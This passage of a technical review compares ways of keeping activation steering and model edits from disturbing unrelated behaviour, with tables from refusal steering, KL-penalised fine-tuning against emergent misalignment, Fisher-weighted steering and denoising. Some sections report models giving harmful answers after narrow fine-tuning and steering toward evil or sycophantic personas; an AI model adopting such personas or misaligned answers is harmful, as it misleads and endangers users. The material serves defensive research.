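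| Model | Vector | Harmless prompts fully answered (%) | Harmful requests answered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 56.3 | 32.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Refusal | 38.4 | 14.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | OPIUM | 61.3 | 27.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 43.7 | 25.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Refusal | 39.0 | 15.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | OPIUM | 41.0 | 20.3 |

On Qwen, OPIUM restored the harmless answers but lost nearly three quarters of the reduction in harmful answers. On Llama, it kept half of that reduction and restored less than half of the lost harmless answers. AlphaSteer separated harmful and harmless cases much better on its own tests, which suggests that making the edit depend on the activation is worth the extra matrix, although the two methods were tested against different attacks.

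### Activation distance and KL during fine-tuning

Engineers can also apply a paired penalty while fine-tuning a model's weights. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg et al., 2026) compares two such penalties. Emergent misalignment is a side effect in which training on narrow harmful data, such as code with hidden vulnerabilities, makes a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions.

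One penalty, LDIFS, is the squared distance between the activations of the model being trained and those of the original model, measured at every fifth layer and every token position. The other is the KL divergence between the two models' next-token probabilities. Kaczér and colleagues chose a weight of 1.0 for LDIFS and 0.1 for KL after preliminary tests. The table shows the percentage of Qwen2.5-7B's answers that were misaligned, on general questions and on questions from the training domain.

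| Training data | General, no penalty | General, LDIFS | General, KL | In-domain, no penalty | In-domain, LDIFS | In-domain, KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0 | 3.6 | 0.4 | 51.6 | 53.0 | 25.7 |
| Legal | 25.3 | 26.8 | 2.2 | 22.7 | 22.0 | 8.7 |
| Medical | 19.8 | 20.2 | 1.6 | 51.7 | 51.3 | 35.8 |
| Security | 26.3 | 24.4 | 2.0 | 16.8 | 17.7 | 6.6 |

The KL penalty removed about nine tenths of the general misalignment, while LDIFS removed almost none. But the KL penalty also hindered learning on an arithmetic task that swaps the meanings of operators such as plus and minus. Models trained with ordinary fine-tuning or LDIFS solved 30 to 38 per cent of the problems, while those trained with the KL penalty solved at most 1 per cent. On a more realistic task, answering questions in Faroese, the KL penalty did not reduce accuracy, which was 44.6 per cent with the penalty and 41.6 per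 cent without it.

Each score comes from a single run, but the gaps in general misalignment are consistent across all four datasets. These gaps are weaker evidence against activation-distance penalties in general, because LDIFS affected neither harmful nor harmless learning, as we would expect if the penalty barely constrained training at this weight. Plain squared distance also ignores how strongly each change affects the answer.

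A simpler explanation for the KL penalty's failure on the arithmetic task is that Kaczér and colleagues compute it on the fine-tuning data, where the model has to change its answers. Computing it on a separate set of reference inputs would avoid this conflict. Their best method supports using separate inputs, although it trains on them instead of penalising changes on them. Mixing in 5 per cent carefully chosen harmless examples cut general misalignment by 94 per cent on average and left in-domain learning intact.

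### Inputs outside the reference set

All these methods protect an input only to the extent that it resembles the reference inputs. Under a null-space constraint, a new activation has a part inside the protected directions and a remainder, and the edit's effect depends only on the remainder. Sheng and colleagues found that, on harmless test prompts, the protected part made up 96 to 99 per cent of the activations' squared length, depending on the layer of Llama-3.1-8B.

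When they removed all mathematics from the reference prompts, the average share for mathematics questions fell from 97 to 92 per cent, and the remainder grew from about 17 to 28 per cent of the activation's length. But accuracy hardly changed on Llama and Gemma, and the largest drop was from 95 to 91 per cent, on one test with Qwen. The other kinds of text had evidently covered most of the directions needed for mathematics.

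Using fewer prompts did more harm. With 3,000 harmless prompts instead of 14,000, Llama's ability score fell from 67.3 to 52.9, and it answered 58 per cent of safe but dangerous-sounding questions, down from 91 per cent. Its refusal rate on attacks stayed high, so testing only the target behaviour would not have revealed the problem.

The kind of text used to estimate C matters as well as the amount. Knowledge-editing methods usually use Wikipedia. In *Moir*, Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that with this choice, mathematics and coding collapse after many edits while general knowledge survives. They made 2,000 edits to OLMo-2 with MEMIT. Replacing Wikipedia with a sample of the model's pretraining data raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 35.2 to 48.5 per cent, and on a coding test from 14.0 to 23.8 per cent, but made the edits slightly less successful.

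Developers rarely publish their pretraining data, and later training changes the model's activations, so Kwon and colleagues have the model generate the reference text. Starting from the beginning-of-text marker produced too many chat-style openings such as "Certainly!", so they start each text with one random token from the vocabulary. Longer random openings worked less well, probably because they lead the model to generate text unlike its normal output. After 20,000 edits to Qwen3-8B with AlphaEdit, accuracy on GSM8K was 79.9 per cent with self-generated reference text and 10.9 per cent with Wikipedia. Generating the text takes about two hours per model.

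Self-generated text can still miss abilities that the model seldom uses unprompted. An exact null-space constraint would protect a direction that appears in one reference input as fully as one that appears in thousands. An eigenvalue cut-off, however, usually treats a rarely used direction as unused and leaves it unprotected, much as COAST gives rare features little weight. To protect a rare type of input, such as requests for emergency medical advice, engineers have to include many examples of it or give it extra weight in C.

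## Penalising the change in the model's outputs

A penalty on activations can charge for changes that have no effect on what the model writes. Engineers can instead leave the activations free and penalise changes in the next-token probabilities. The usual measure is the KL divergence, which for two distributions p and q over the vocabulary is

KL(p‖q) = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ).

It is zero only when p and q are identical. The reference is the unedited model's output on the same text, whereas CDAS compares the patched model's output with that of a source run whose answer the patched model should reproduce.

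### An early KL penalty

De Cao, Schmid and colleagues (2021), in *Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking*, used such a penalty to look for small groups of units with a single job, such as deciding whether a verb is singular or plural. They studied an LSTM, a recurrent network of a type that predates today's language models, with 1,300 hidden units. Their intervention replaces the values of a few units with learned constants:

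ĥ = (1 − m) ⊙ h + m ⊙ b.

Here m is a list of zeros and ones that selects the units, b holds the constants, and ⊙ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. Training lowers the probability of the model's more likely verb form relative to the other form, and limits the number of selected units. The KL term, averaged over all positions in the sentence, discourages changes to other predictions.

In a second task, De Cao and colleagues switched the pronoun "he" or "she" after the name of a profession. For both tasks, they intervened either only at the subject or at every word.

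| Task and intervention | Predictions flipped, no KL term (%) | Predictions flipped, KL term (%) | KL, no KL term | KL, KL term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verb, subject only | 88.0 | 88.8 | 0.034 | 0.032 |
| Verb, every word | 99.8 | 99.3 | 0.208 | 0.075 |
| Pronoun, subject only | 98.6 | 95.8 | 0.011 | 0.009 |
| Pronoun, every word | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.104 | 0.075 |

De Cao and colleagues concluded that the KL term mattered little, and took this as a sign that specialised units handle these tasks. That is a fair reading of the subject-only results. But when they intervened at every word in the verb task, the term reduced the divergence by nearly two thirds and lowered the success rate by half a percentage point. Those interventions changed only about three units, so keeping an edit sparse doesn't by itself prevent changes to other predictions.

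### Separating wanted from unwanted changes

The average in that KL term includes the position of the verb, where the prediction is supposed to change. Part of the penalty therefore discourages that change. The same conflict may have stopped KL-penalised fine-tuning from learning the swapped arithmetic operators.

*The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026) separates the two kinds of change. Suppose that after "He is my" a model gives "father" a probability of 0.4, "mother" 0.1 and "friend" 0.5. We want to raise "mother" from 20 to 80 per cent of the combined probability of "father" and "mother". Both edits in the table do this, but the second also moves probability to "friend".

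| Output | father | mother | friend | KL(edited‖original) | KL(original‖edited) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Edit within the pair | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Edit with leakage | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.34 | 0.56 |

The order of the two distributions in the KL divergence determines which edit gets the smaller penalty. KL(original‖edited) weights the intended change by the word pair's original probability, which is fixed. KL(edited‖original) weights it by the pair's probability after the edit, so an edit can lower the penalty by moving probability away from the pair. Park and colleagues identify this as a cause of leakage to unrelated words.

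They prove that if the output splits cleanly into the concept and everything else, then among final-layer edits that change the concept by a given amount, the one with the smallest KL(original‖edited) also disturbs everything else least. Their method, dual steering, approximates this edit in small steps. In tests on Gemma-3-4B, it preserved unrelated predictions better than adding the concept direction to the activation did. Plain addition sometimes did well too, typically when the pair's total probability stayed roughly constant.

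### The divergence of a whole response

Steering one token of a response changes the context for the tokens after it. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (Entesari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with MISVO. For a single prompt, MISVO learns a separate steering vector uₜ for each position t of the response. It adds uₜ to the last-layer activation, just before the output matrix W turns that activation into logits, the scores that determine the token probabilities.

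MISVO has no desired answers to imitate. An external evaluator gives each complete response y a reward R(y), and the ideal objective is to maximise

E[R(y)] − λ KL(π_u‖π_ref),

where π_u and π_ref are the distributions over whole responses with and without steering. This divergence is the sum of the next-token divergences at all positions, averaged over text that the steered model writes.

For a given text, each next-token divergence has an exact formula. The difficulty is the average, because uₜ influences which token comes next and therefore which contexts occur later. The gradient with respect to uₜ has one part for the direct effect on token t and another for this indirect effect:

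E[∇ log π_u(yₜ) × ℓ],

where ℓ is the log-ratio of the steered to the unsteered probability of the rest of the response. Engineers have to estimate this part from sampled responses. The log-ratio adds up contributions from hundreds of tokens and can vary greatly between samples, so the estimate is noisy.

### The Fisher matrix as a variance

MISVO omits the indirect part and approximates the direct one. Let δ = Wu be the change in the logits at one position, and suppose we apply it gradually, as sδ with s rising from 0 to 1. The exact divergence of the edited distribution from the original is

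KL = ∫₀¹ s Varₛ(δᵢ) ds,

where Varₛ(δᵢ) is the variance of the logit change over tokens i drawn from the distribution at stage s. If this variance kept its initial value throughout, the integral would be half of it:

KL ≈ ½ Var₀(δᵢ) = ½ uᵀFu, with F = Wᵀ(diag(π) − ππᵀ)W.

Here π is the vector of unedited probabilities, and F is the Fisher information matrix. The variance is the right quantity because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, and a constant change has zero variance.

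Suppose a vocabulary has two tokens, each with probability 0.5, and one token's logit rises by 1. The logit change is 1 with probability 0.5 and 0 otherwise, so its variance is 0.25 and the approximation gives 0.125. That token's new probability is 0.731, so the exact divergence is 0.731 log(0.731/0.5) + 0.269 log(0.269/0.5) = 0.111.

| Original probabilities | Logit raised by 1 | Approximation | Exact KL |
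|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | either | 0.125 | 0.111 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | likelier token | 0.045 | 0.026 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | less likely token | 0.045 | 0.073 |

The approximation is too high when the edit makes the output more certain, because the variance shrinks between the original output and the edited one. It is too low when the less likely token gains probability, because the variance grows.

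The second kind of error can be very large. If a token has a probability of one in a million and its logit rises by 20, its probability becomes 0.998. The exact divergence is about 13.8, but the approximation gives 0.0002. A penalty based on the original probabilities can therefore stay close to zero when a large edit makes a very unlikely token dominate.

### How MISVO searches for a response

The algorithm repeats a cycle of sampling and updating:

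1. Set all steering vectors to zero, sample K responses and score them. Use the contexts in these responses to estimate an average Fisher matrix Fₜ for each position, and keep it fixed from then on.
2. Compare each response's reward with the average reward of the other K − 1.
3. At each position, compute a reward gradient gₜ that favours the tokens of better-than-average responses.
4. Update each vector: uₜ → uₜ + η(gₜ − λFₜuₜ), where η is the step size.
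5. Sample K new responses with the updated vectors and return to step 2. After N rounds, output the response with the highest reward.

Computing the penalty requires only the product Fₜuₜ. For one context, this means multiplying u by W to get the logit changes, subtracting their average, weighting by the token probabilities and multiplying by Wᵀ. This avoids storing the full Fisher matrix or backpropagating through the model's layers.

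Entesari and colleagues prove that, for responses of a fixed length, the error in this penalty gradient shrinks with the square of the steering vectors' size. The gradient shrinks only in proportion to their size, so the approximation becomes accurate as steering approaches zero. The proof doesn't guarantee accuracy for large vectors or limit how errors accumulate over many updates. One constant in the error bound grows with the square root of the vocabulary size (about 316 for 100,000 tokens), so the bound can be very loose.

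### Rewards and measured divergence

Entesari and colleagues tested MISVO on 500 prompts from Stanford Human Preferences, where a small reward model scored the responses, and on 120 programming problems from MBPP+, where the reward was the share of tests passed. They compared it with best-of-N, which samples the same number of responses from the unedited model and keeps the best, and with AISP, which steers the same activations by trying random changes and giving more weight to those with high rewards. Each method sampled 256 responses per prompt on the two smaller models and 1,024 on the others. For the programming problems, the table shows the better of two AISP settings.

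| Model | Reward, Best-of-N | Reward, AISP | Reward, MISVO | Tests passed, Best-of-N (%) | Tests passed, AISP (%) | Tests passed, MISVO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-1.2B | 8.70 | 9.09 | 9.29 | 70.3 | 67.5 | 73.9 |
| Gemma3-4B | 9.10 | 9.27 | 9.56 | 73.9 | 74.2 | 76.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 9.78 | 11.07 | 10.80 | 73.3 | 70.8 | 73.3 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 9.81 | 10.00 | 10.25 | not tested | not tested | not tested |

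MISVO came first in five of the seven comparisons and tied with Best-of-N in another. Its diversity score, which falls when a response repeats phrases, was 0.716 to 0.735 on the preference prompts, compared with 0.688 to 0.721 for Best-of-N. On code, its diversity score was equal or slightly lower. The same reward model guided the search and scored the results, so the preference scores don't establish that people would like the responses better.

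The search also takes a lot of time and memory. On the smallest model, MISVO took 49 seconds per prompt and used 10.7 gigabytes of memory, while Best-of-N took 24 seconds and used 3.7 gigabytes. Given the same time as MISVO, Best-of-N could sample about twice as many responses.

Entesari and colleagues also measured the KL divergence on 100 prompts with LFM2.5-1.2B, because diversity doesn't measure how far the output distribution has moved. They summed the divergence over all positions in the unsteered model's responses.

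| Method | Reward | Length of steering vectors | KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| MISVO (Fisher penalty) | 9.60 | 339.9 | 47.5 |
| Steering without a penalty | 9.31 | 474.6 | 162.2 |
| Direct KL penalty | 8.49 | 459.3 | 120.1 |
| Plain size penalty | 8.39 | 48.3 | 0.92 |
| AISP | 9.28 | 2631.7 | 303.9 |
| Best-of-N | 8.89 | none | none |

The Fisher penalty cut the divergence by about 70 per cent compared with unpenalised steering, without lowering the reward. The responses had at most 512 tokens, so a total of 47.5 still averages at least 0.09 per token, not far below the first two-token example. The measurement uses text from the unsteered model, so it leaves out contexts that arise only under steering.

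The comparison with the plain size penalty is not a fair test of the Fisher weighting. The size penalty kept the vectors so short that they hardly changed the output, and a smaller penalty weight might have produced a much better tradeoff. A fair test would compare the rewards reached under each penalty at equal divergence.

The direct KL penalty's poor result is more surprising, since the Fisher penalty is supposed to approximate it. Noise in the indirect part of the gradient is a plausible explanation, but Entesari and colleagues don't identify the cause. A more exact penalty didn't help in another test either, where recomputing the Fisher matrix during the search lowered the reward from 9.26 to 8.92.

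### Fisher weighting at earlier layers

Wang and colleagues provide a better comparison between Fisher weighting and plain size. Most steering acts on middle layers, so they carry the Fisher matrix back to the edited layer as

G = JᵀFJ,

where J contains the derivatives of the last-layer activation with respect to the edited one. They use G as the matrix M in the quadratic cost uᵀMu. On GPT-2 Small, most of this cost comes from a few directions: the effective number was about 18 of 768 at layer 3 and 131 at layer 11. A step of a given length can therefore have a large effect on the output or almost none.

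They steered three models to change a verb's form, for example from "run" to "runs", and compared edits that reached the same probability of the new form. They measured damage as the KL divergence over all tokens outside the verb pairs, which excludes the intended change. At the median, replacing G with the identity matrix made this divergence 1.30 times as large on GPT-2 Small, 1.79 times on Llama-3-8B and 2.45 times on Qwen3-8B. The figures for the two larger models come from early and middle layers. At the deepest layers tested, the advantage of using G was no longer statistically significant.

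This is good evidence that the weighting itself reduces side effects on the next token, but it covers only verb endings, and only cases where both methods reached the target.

### Setting a steering strength from a KL budget

Engineers can also choose a steering vector first and use the KL divergence only to limit its strength. *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram, 2025) does this to shorten the reasoning that models write before an answer. It uses 50 questions, each with a long solution by the model and a concise one by GPT-4o. The steering vector v is the average difference between the final-token activations for the concise and the long solutions.

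Their limit starts from the inequality KL ≤ ¼‖Δz‖², where Δz is the change in the logits. In the first two-token example this gives 0.25, about twice the exact value. Let a be the length of the logit change per unit of steering strength γ, and let L limit how quickly the model's sensitivity changes along v. Then

KL ≤ ¼a²γ² + ¼Laγ³ + (1/16)L²γ⁴.

If L is close to zero, a budget ε allows a strength of 2√ε/a, which is 0.063 for their budget of 0.001 and a = 1. With L = 10, their full formula reduces this to about 0.045.

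The resulting strengths were 0.275 for the Qwen-based model, 0.46 for the Llama-based one and 0.50 for QwQ-32B. MATH500, like GSM8K, is a set of math problems.

| Model | Test | Accuracy, unsteered (%) | Accuracy, steered (%) | Tokens, unsteered | Tokens, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | MATH500 | 88.8 | 89.0 | 3,984 | 1,543 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | GSM8K | 88.6 | 88.6 | 1,080 | 536 |
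| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-LLaMA-8B | MATH500 | 89.2 | 89.2 | 3,554 | 2,353 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-LLaMA-8B | GSM8K | 89.1 | 89.3 | 2,610 | 850 |
| QwQ-32B | MATH500 | 93.8 | 94.2 | 4,508 | 2,222 |
| QwQ-32B | GSM8K | 96.5 | 96.4 | 1,530 | 830 |

Steering shortened the reasoning by 34 to 67 per cent and changed accuracy by at most 0.4 points. Much of this reduction is possible without steering. Asking the Qwen-based model for brief drafts reduced its MATH500 reasoning to 1,852 tokens, with 88.2 per cent accuracy. When Azizi and colleagues varied the steering strength on this model, accuracy began to fall near the value given by their formula, which suggests that the formula can replace a search over strengths.

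Azizi and colleagues report no measurements that show whether the divergence stayed within the budget. They set a to the median over 50 activations, so the formula underestimates the response of about half of those activations. The inequality also covers only a single edit, but the method edits every generated token, and earlier edits affect later tokens through attention. Even if every token met the budget exactly, the divergences would add up to about 1.5 over 1,543 tokens.

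*Steering Without Breaking* (2026) explicitly accounts for this accumulation in diffusion language models, which generate text by revising it over many steps. It adds up the second-order penalties from all steps and limits the total.

A KL penalty can also train the model to change its outputs less when steered. *Steering Without Side Effects* (2024) applies random steering vectors during training and penalises divergence from the original model's output. According to the paper, this could in theory suppress the intended effects of steering along with the side effects.

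### Harmless internal changes and contexts outside the sample

Output penalties ignore harmless internal changes, which is an advantage when the aim is control, but they cover only the contexts in which engineers compute them. In the earlier example of the edit (1, c), the second coordinate matters only for a separate yes-or-no task, where we can take the probability of "yes" to be σ(h₂). If the reference inputs don't include that task, the KL penalty is the same for every c. Adding one prompt from the task makes the penalty depend on c. If h₂ = 2 on that prompt, the edit (1, −3) lowers the probability of "yes" from 0.88 to 0.27, and the divergence is about 1.0.

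How serious this gap is depends on which layer is edited. In MISVO, the edited activation feeds only the output matrix, so the next-token probabilities fully capture its immediate effect, and it can affect later outputs only through the tokens the model generates. An edit in a middle layer also changes the information that later positions receive through attention, so a penalty on the next token alone can miss part of its effect. The problem is worse for interpretability, because a dormant change can leave the sampled outputs the same while changing how the model computes them.

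Wang and colleagues note a related limit of the Fisher approximation. The approximation is accurate only to second order, so a large step in a direction that G does not penalise may still change the output. Among edits with the same penalty, they choose the shortest, which has no component in those directions. In practice, they also add a small multiple of the identity matrix to G. This adds a weak penalty on the size of the edit, which discourages internal changes that have no basis in the sampled outputs.

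## Staying close to natural states beyond mean and covariance

A penalty on the mean and covariance can miss large departures from natural activations when those activations form a ring. Suppose they lie evenly around a circle of radius 1 centred at (0, 0). Each coordinate then has a variance of 0.5, and the covariance between the two is 0. Activations that evenly fill a disc of radius 1.41 have the same mean and covariance, although half of them lie inside the ring and half outside it. Mahalanobis distance is also misleading here, because it is 1.41 for every natural activation and 0 at the centre. Any limit on this distance that allows the natural activations therefore also allows the centre, where none of them lie.

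Language models do contain such rings. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* describes one in Llama 3.1 8B, where the average activations for the seven days of the week lie in order around a loop, with Sunday next to Monday. If the days were evenly spaced on a circle, the midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Thursday would be only 0.22 of the radius from the centre.

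### A natural target for each edit

Grant and colleagues compare each edited activation with natural ones that already carry the intended information. Suppose a researcher believes that a model stores a colour and a shape, and copies "red" from one run into a run about a blue square. If the patch works, the result should represent a red square. The target is therefore the average activation over m natural inputs about red squares, which they call a counterfactual latent (CL) vector. For an edited activation ĥ and its target h_CL, the loss is

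L_CL = ½‖ĥ − h_CL‖² − ½ cos(ĥ, h_CL).

The training loss adds λL_CL to the DAS loss, which rewards the answer that the swap should cause. L_CL reaches its minimum of −0.5 when the two vectors are equal. The squared-distance term usually dominates. If both vectors have length 10 and point 5.7 degrees apart, it contributes 0.5, while the second term rises by only 0.0025. Because every edit has its own target, L_CL also penalizes errors that leave the batch statistics unchanged, such as two edits that end up at each other's targets.

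The average can be a poor target. In the earlier network with a silent unit, the class-A mean did not itself count as class A. With this mean as the target, L_CL is about −0.34 for both edited states and −0.18 for both natural class-A states, so the edited states have a better loss than the natural ones. Treating the two class-A cases as different values of a variable would solve this, because each target would then be a natural state. In general, with finer labels, each average combines more similar states but draws on fewer natural examples.

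Grant and colleagues ran into this shortage when they applied the loss to Boundless DAS on a 7-billion-parameter Llama-based model. The task involves continuous values, so the dataset seldom contained an input with exactly the right combination, and they had to generate a matching text for each edit. As they raised λ from zero, the earth mover's distance between edited and natural activations fell, while the share of patches that produced the intended answer stayed the same or rose slightly. They report this only for small values of λ.

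### Restricting the loss to causal coordinates

A second version ignores the coordinates that the researcher's hypothesis treats as irrelevant. Let A be the linear map that DAS learns, and let D_v keep the coordinates assigned to variable v and set the others to zero. The part of an activation that belongs to v is

ĥ_v = A⁻¹D_vAĥ.

The loss is the sum, over all variables, of L_CL between this part and the same part of the target. The target's part also depends on A, so Grant and colleagues treat it as a constant when they compute the gradient, which stops training from lowering the loss by moving the target. Because the loss ignores the remaining coordinates, it permits harmless shifts in them, but it would also miss a harmful shift if the hypothesis is wrong that those coordinates are irrelevant.

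They tested this version on simulated activations with 18 coordinates. Two coordinates determine which of ten classes an activation belongs to, and the other 16 are noise. They trained a small network to recognise the classes, then trained DAS using either only its usual behavioural loss or only the restricted CL loss.

| Training loss | Earth mover's distance along the two class coordinates | Accuracy of patches |
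|---|---|---|
| Behavioural loss | 0.032 | 0.997 |
| Restricted CL loss | 0.007 | 0.9988 |

Part of the gap in distance could come from how Grant and colleagues selected the final maps. They kept the behavioural map with the best accuracy and the CL map with the smallest distance. This also makes the CL map's accuracy more impressive, since it matched the behavioural map's without being selected for accuracy.

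They also tested whether a smaller shift helps a learned map transfer to other classes. They divided eight of the classes into a closely spaced and a widely spaced group, trained a network and a map on each, and tested each map on the other group. Maps trained with the CL loss transferred better. Across 30 training runs, each 0.1 increase in the earth mover's distance during training was associated with a 3.4 percentage point drop in transfer accuracy, and the distance accounted for 73 per cent of the variation.

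This is a correlation across runs with three different losses, so the choice of loss could affect distance and transfer separately. The regression's errors are also strongly skewed, with a few runs far below the fitted line. Grant and colleagues note that they tested the restricted loss only in simple synthetic settings and that it discourages harmless shifts as well as harmful ones.

### Denoising a steered activation

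The CL loss needs labels for the variables in question. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (Luo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) avoids the need for labels by training a second network, called a generative latent prior (GLP), to model the whole distribution of natural activations. Its reference distribution is the unedited model's activations at one middle layer on a billion tokens of web text.

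For training, they rescale each coordinate to mean 0 and variance 1 and mix the activation z₀ with Gaussian noise ε:

z_t = (1 − t)z₀ + tε.

The network receives z_t and the noise level t, and learns to predict ε − z₀. Small steps against this direction turn a noisy vector back into a plausible activation. To correct a steered activation, GLP uses the same process from an intermediate noise level:

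1. Add the steering vector and rescale the result as in training.
2. Mix it with noise at level t. Luo and colleagues use t = 0.5.
3. Remove the noise in 20 steps.
4. Undo the rescaling and let the model continue from the new activation.

The network learned only from natural activations, so its steps move steered activations towards them. The correction happens after steering and adds no penalty to the training of the steering vector.

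The noise level controls how much of the original edit remains. For example, the activation halfway between Monday and Thursday lies at 0.22 of the ring's radius. A perfect denoiser would always return it to the ring, but the noise may first have moved it to the wrong side. It would end up on the intended half of the ring 90 per cent of the time at t = 0.2, 62 per cent at t = 0.5 and 53 per cent at t = 0.8, which is hardly better than chance.

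Denoising also weakens edits when the natural distribution has no hole. For Gaussian activations with unit variances and a correlation of 0.8, a perfect denoiser at t = 0.5 turns the edit (1, 0) into (0.61, 0.20) on average. The second coordinate moves with the first, as it does in natural activations, but the intended change is 39 per cent smaller. Engineers would have to steer harder to restore its original size.

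### What GLP improved

Luo and colleagues first checked whether the network's samples resemble real activations. On Llama-3.1-8B, the Fréchet distance between the two was 5.93, compared with 6.91 for a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions and 2.60 between two sets of real activations. The Fréchet distance uses the same formula as the Gaussian Wasserstein distance, so it compares only the mean and covariance. A ring and a disc with the same mean and covariance would have a distance of zero.

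A second check covers more than the mean and covariance. Adding noise to unedited activations, denoising them with GLP and passing them back to the model raised its loss by 0.051, or about 5 per cent higher perplexity, while the autoencoder raised the loss by 0.198. GLP therefore retains most of the information that the model needs, but it raises the loss even when there is nothing to correct.

Luo and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B with 500 directions from a sparse autoencoder, and steered its chat version towards evil, sycophantic and hallucinating personas. A language model judged how strongly each text expressed the target concept and how fluent it was. Over a range of steering strengths, GLP gave higher concept scores at the same fluency. The chat results used a GLP trained on the base model, so the correction still worked when the model had changed somewhat.

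These gains are largest for strong steering. With sentiment vectors, GLP helped most when the vector was longer than an average activation. The published examples of the evil persona score 34 out of 100 for fluency both with GLP at strength 3 and without it at strength 2, and both texts are already badly degraded. The higher concept scores are evidence of an advantage, but the higher strength alone isn't, because denoising cancels part of the edit. Luo and colleagues didn't measure how the correction affects accuracy on unrelated tasks in these tests.

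GLP also requires a lot of computation. The version for Llama-3.1-8B has 3.4 billion parameters, and correcting each token takes 20 passes through it. Judging by parameter counts, that is about 8.5 times the computation of one pass through the language model itself. On a smaller Llama model, lower training loss was associated with better steering, but halving the gap to the lowest achievable loss took about 60 times as much computation.

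GLP processes each token separately, without using the surrounding text. It can therefore return an activation that would be natural in another context but is wrong for the current sentence. Limits on Mahalanobis distance have the same weakness. Luo and colleagues suggest giving the network the clean activation as an additional input so that it loses less information.

### Steering along a fitted curve

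When researchers know how the values of a concept relate to each other, they can fit the shape directly. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* does this with questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" The reference activations come from the last token of 49 such prompts, at layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B. The method has four steps:

1. Project the activations onto their 64 main directions of variation.
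2. Average the activations for each correct answer, which gives one point per day.
3. Use the angle of each point in the first two directions as its position u on the ring, and fit a smooth closed curve s(u) through all seven points.
4. To steer between two days, move u gradually from one position to the other and insert s(u) into the model.

A straight path from h₀ to h₁ consists of the points (1 − t)h₀ + th₁. The curved path consists of the points s((1 − t)u₀ + tu₁), so it averages positions along the ring rather than activations.

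On the curved path from Monday to Thursday, the model's most likely answer changes to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. On straight paths, probability jumps between days that aren't neighbours. Near the middle of these straight paths, unrelated words are sometimes more likely than any day.

To measure how natural the outputs are, the researchers fitted another curve through the unedited model's average answer distributions. At each of 50 points along a path, they computed −log Σᵢ√(pᵢqᵢ), where p is the steered distribution and q is the nearest distribution on this curve. The table gives the sum over all 50 points, with lower values meaning more natural outputs.

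| Task | Straight path | Curved path |
|---|---|---|
| Days of the week | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 |

The curve reduces the departure by a factor of about 2.8 on average, though how much that matters depends on the task. The sum Σᵢ√(pᵢqᵢ), which is 1 for identical distributions, averages about 0.98 for weekdays even on straight paths, so the damage is limited to a short stretch of the path. For ages, it averages about 0.76 on straight paths and 0.90 on curved ones.

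Curved and straight steering also differ in more than the path. Curved steering replaces only the 64 fitted components and keeps the rest of the prompt's own activation, while straight steering replaces the whole activation with a mixture of two averages. Some of the improvement could come from keeping the rest of the activation, and testing a straight path within the same 64 directions would show how much.

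The researchers found better evidence for the curve itself by choosing a natural sequence of answer distributions and searching for activations that would produce it, without using the activation curve in the search. For weekdays, the resulting path matched the curve with an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for a straight line. They also extended the method to surfaces. In a task where the model learns a 5 × 5 grid of words from its prompt, steering along one axis of the fitted surface changed the position on that axis and hardly affected the other.

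The advantage is greatest for partial edits. Both paths end at Thursday's average activation, so an engineer who only wants the answer "Thursday" can insert that activation directly. The fitted curve also gives every prompt the same 64 components at a given position, so the edit may erase other information in those directions, such as the question's starting day.

All of these concepts have a known order and appear directly in the next token. The researchers leave abstract behaviours such as refusal and sycophancy to future work, and it isn't obvious what curve an engineer would fit for them. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) uses an autoencoder to learn the surface from the activations, so this step doesn't need labels.

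### Leaving unfamiliar inputs alone

Another way to avoid unnatural states is to steer only when the input resembles the examples used to build the steering method. Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) include this condition in COBRAS, the method introduced in *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering*. They model steering as a Schrödinger bridge, the random movement from undesired to desired activations that differs least from pure diffusion. Activations at one layer have similar lengths, so COBRAS treats them as points on a sphere. It moves each activation in ten small steps towards a weighted average of the desired examples and away from a weighted average of the undesired examples.

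Fitting the bridge gives each undesired example hⱼ⁻ a weight φⱼ and each desired example hᵢ⁺ a weight ψᵢ. The gate uses these weights to measure how well the examples cover an activation x:

u(x) = −log[Σⱼ φⱼK(x, hⱼ⁻) × Σᵢ ψᵢK(x, hᵢ⁺)].

K(x, h) = exp(−d²/2b) is close to 1 when the distance d between x and h is small, and falls towards 0 as d grows. A high u therefore means little support. When the width b is small, only nearby examples count, so the empty centre of a ring gets a high u even though its Mahalanobis distance is zero.

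To turn u into a steering strength, Dalili and colleagues compute it for a set of familiar prompts. Let r be the share of these prompts with a lower u than the new prompt. The gate multiplies the size of each step by

g = min(1, (1 − r)/(1 − p)).

With p = 0.7, a prompt with r = 0.5 gets full steering, one with r = 0.85 gets half, and one less familiar than all the reference prompts gets none. COBRAS computes g at the last token of the prompt and uses it for the whole response.

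The main test fits steering on TruthfulQA, then measures performance on mathematics and general knowledge. It also includes a simpler gate that works with any steering method and is based on the distance to the 32nd-nearest undesired example. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B, and its first column is the share of answers that are both truthful and informative.

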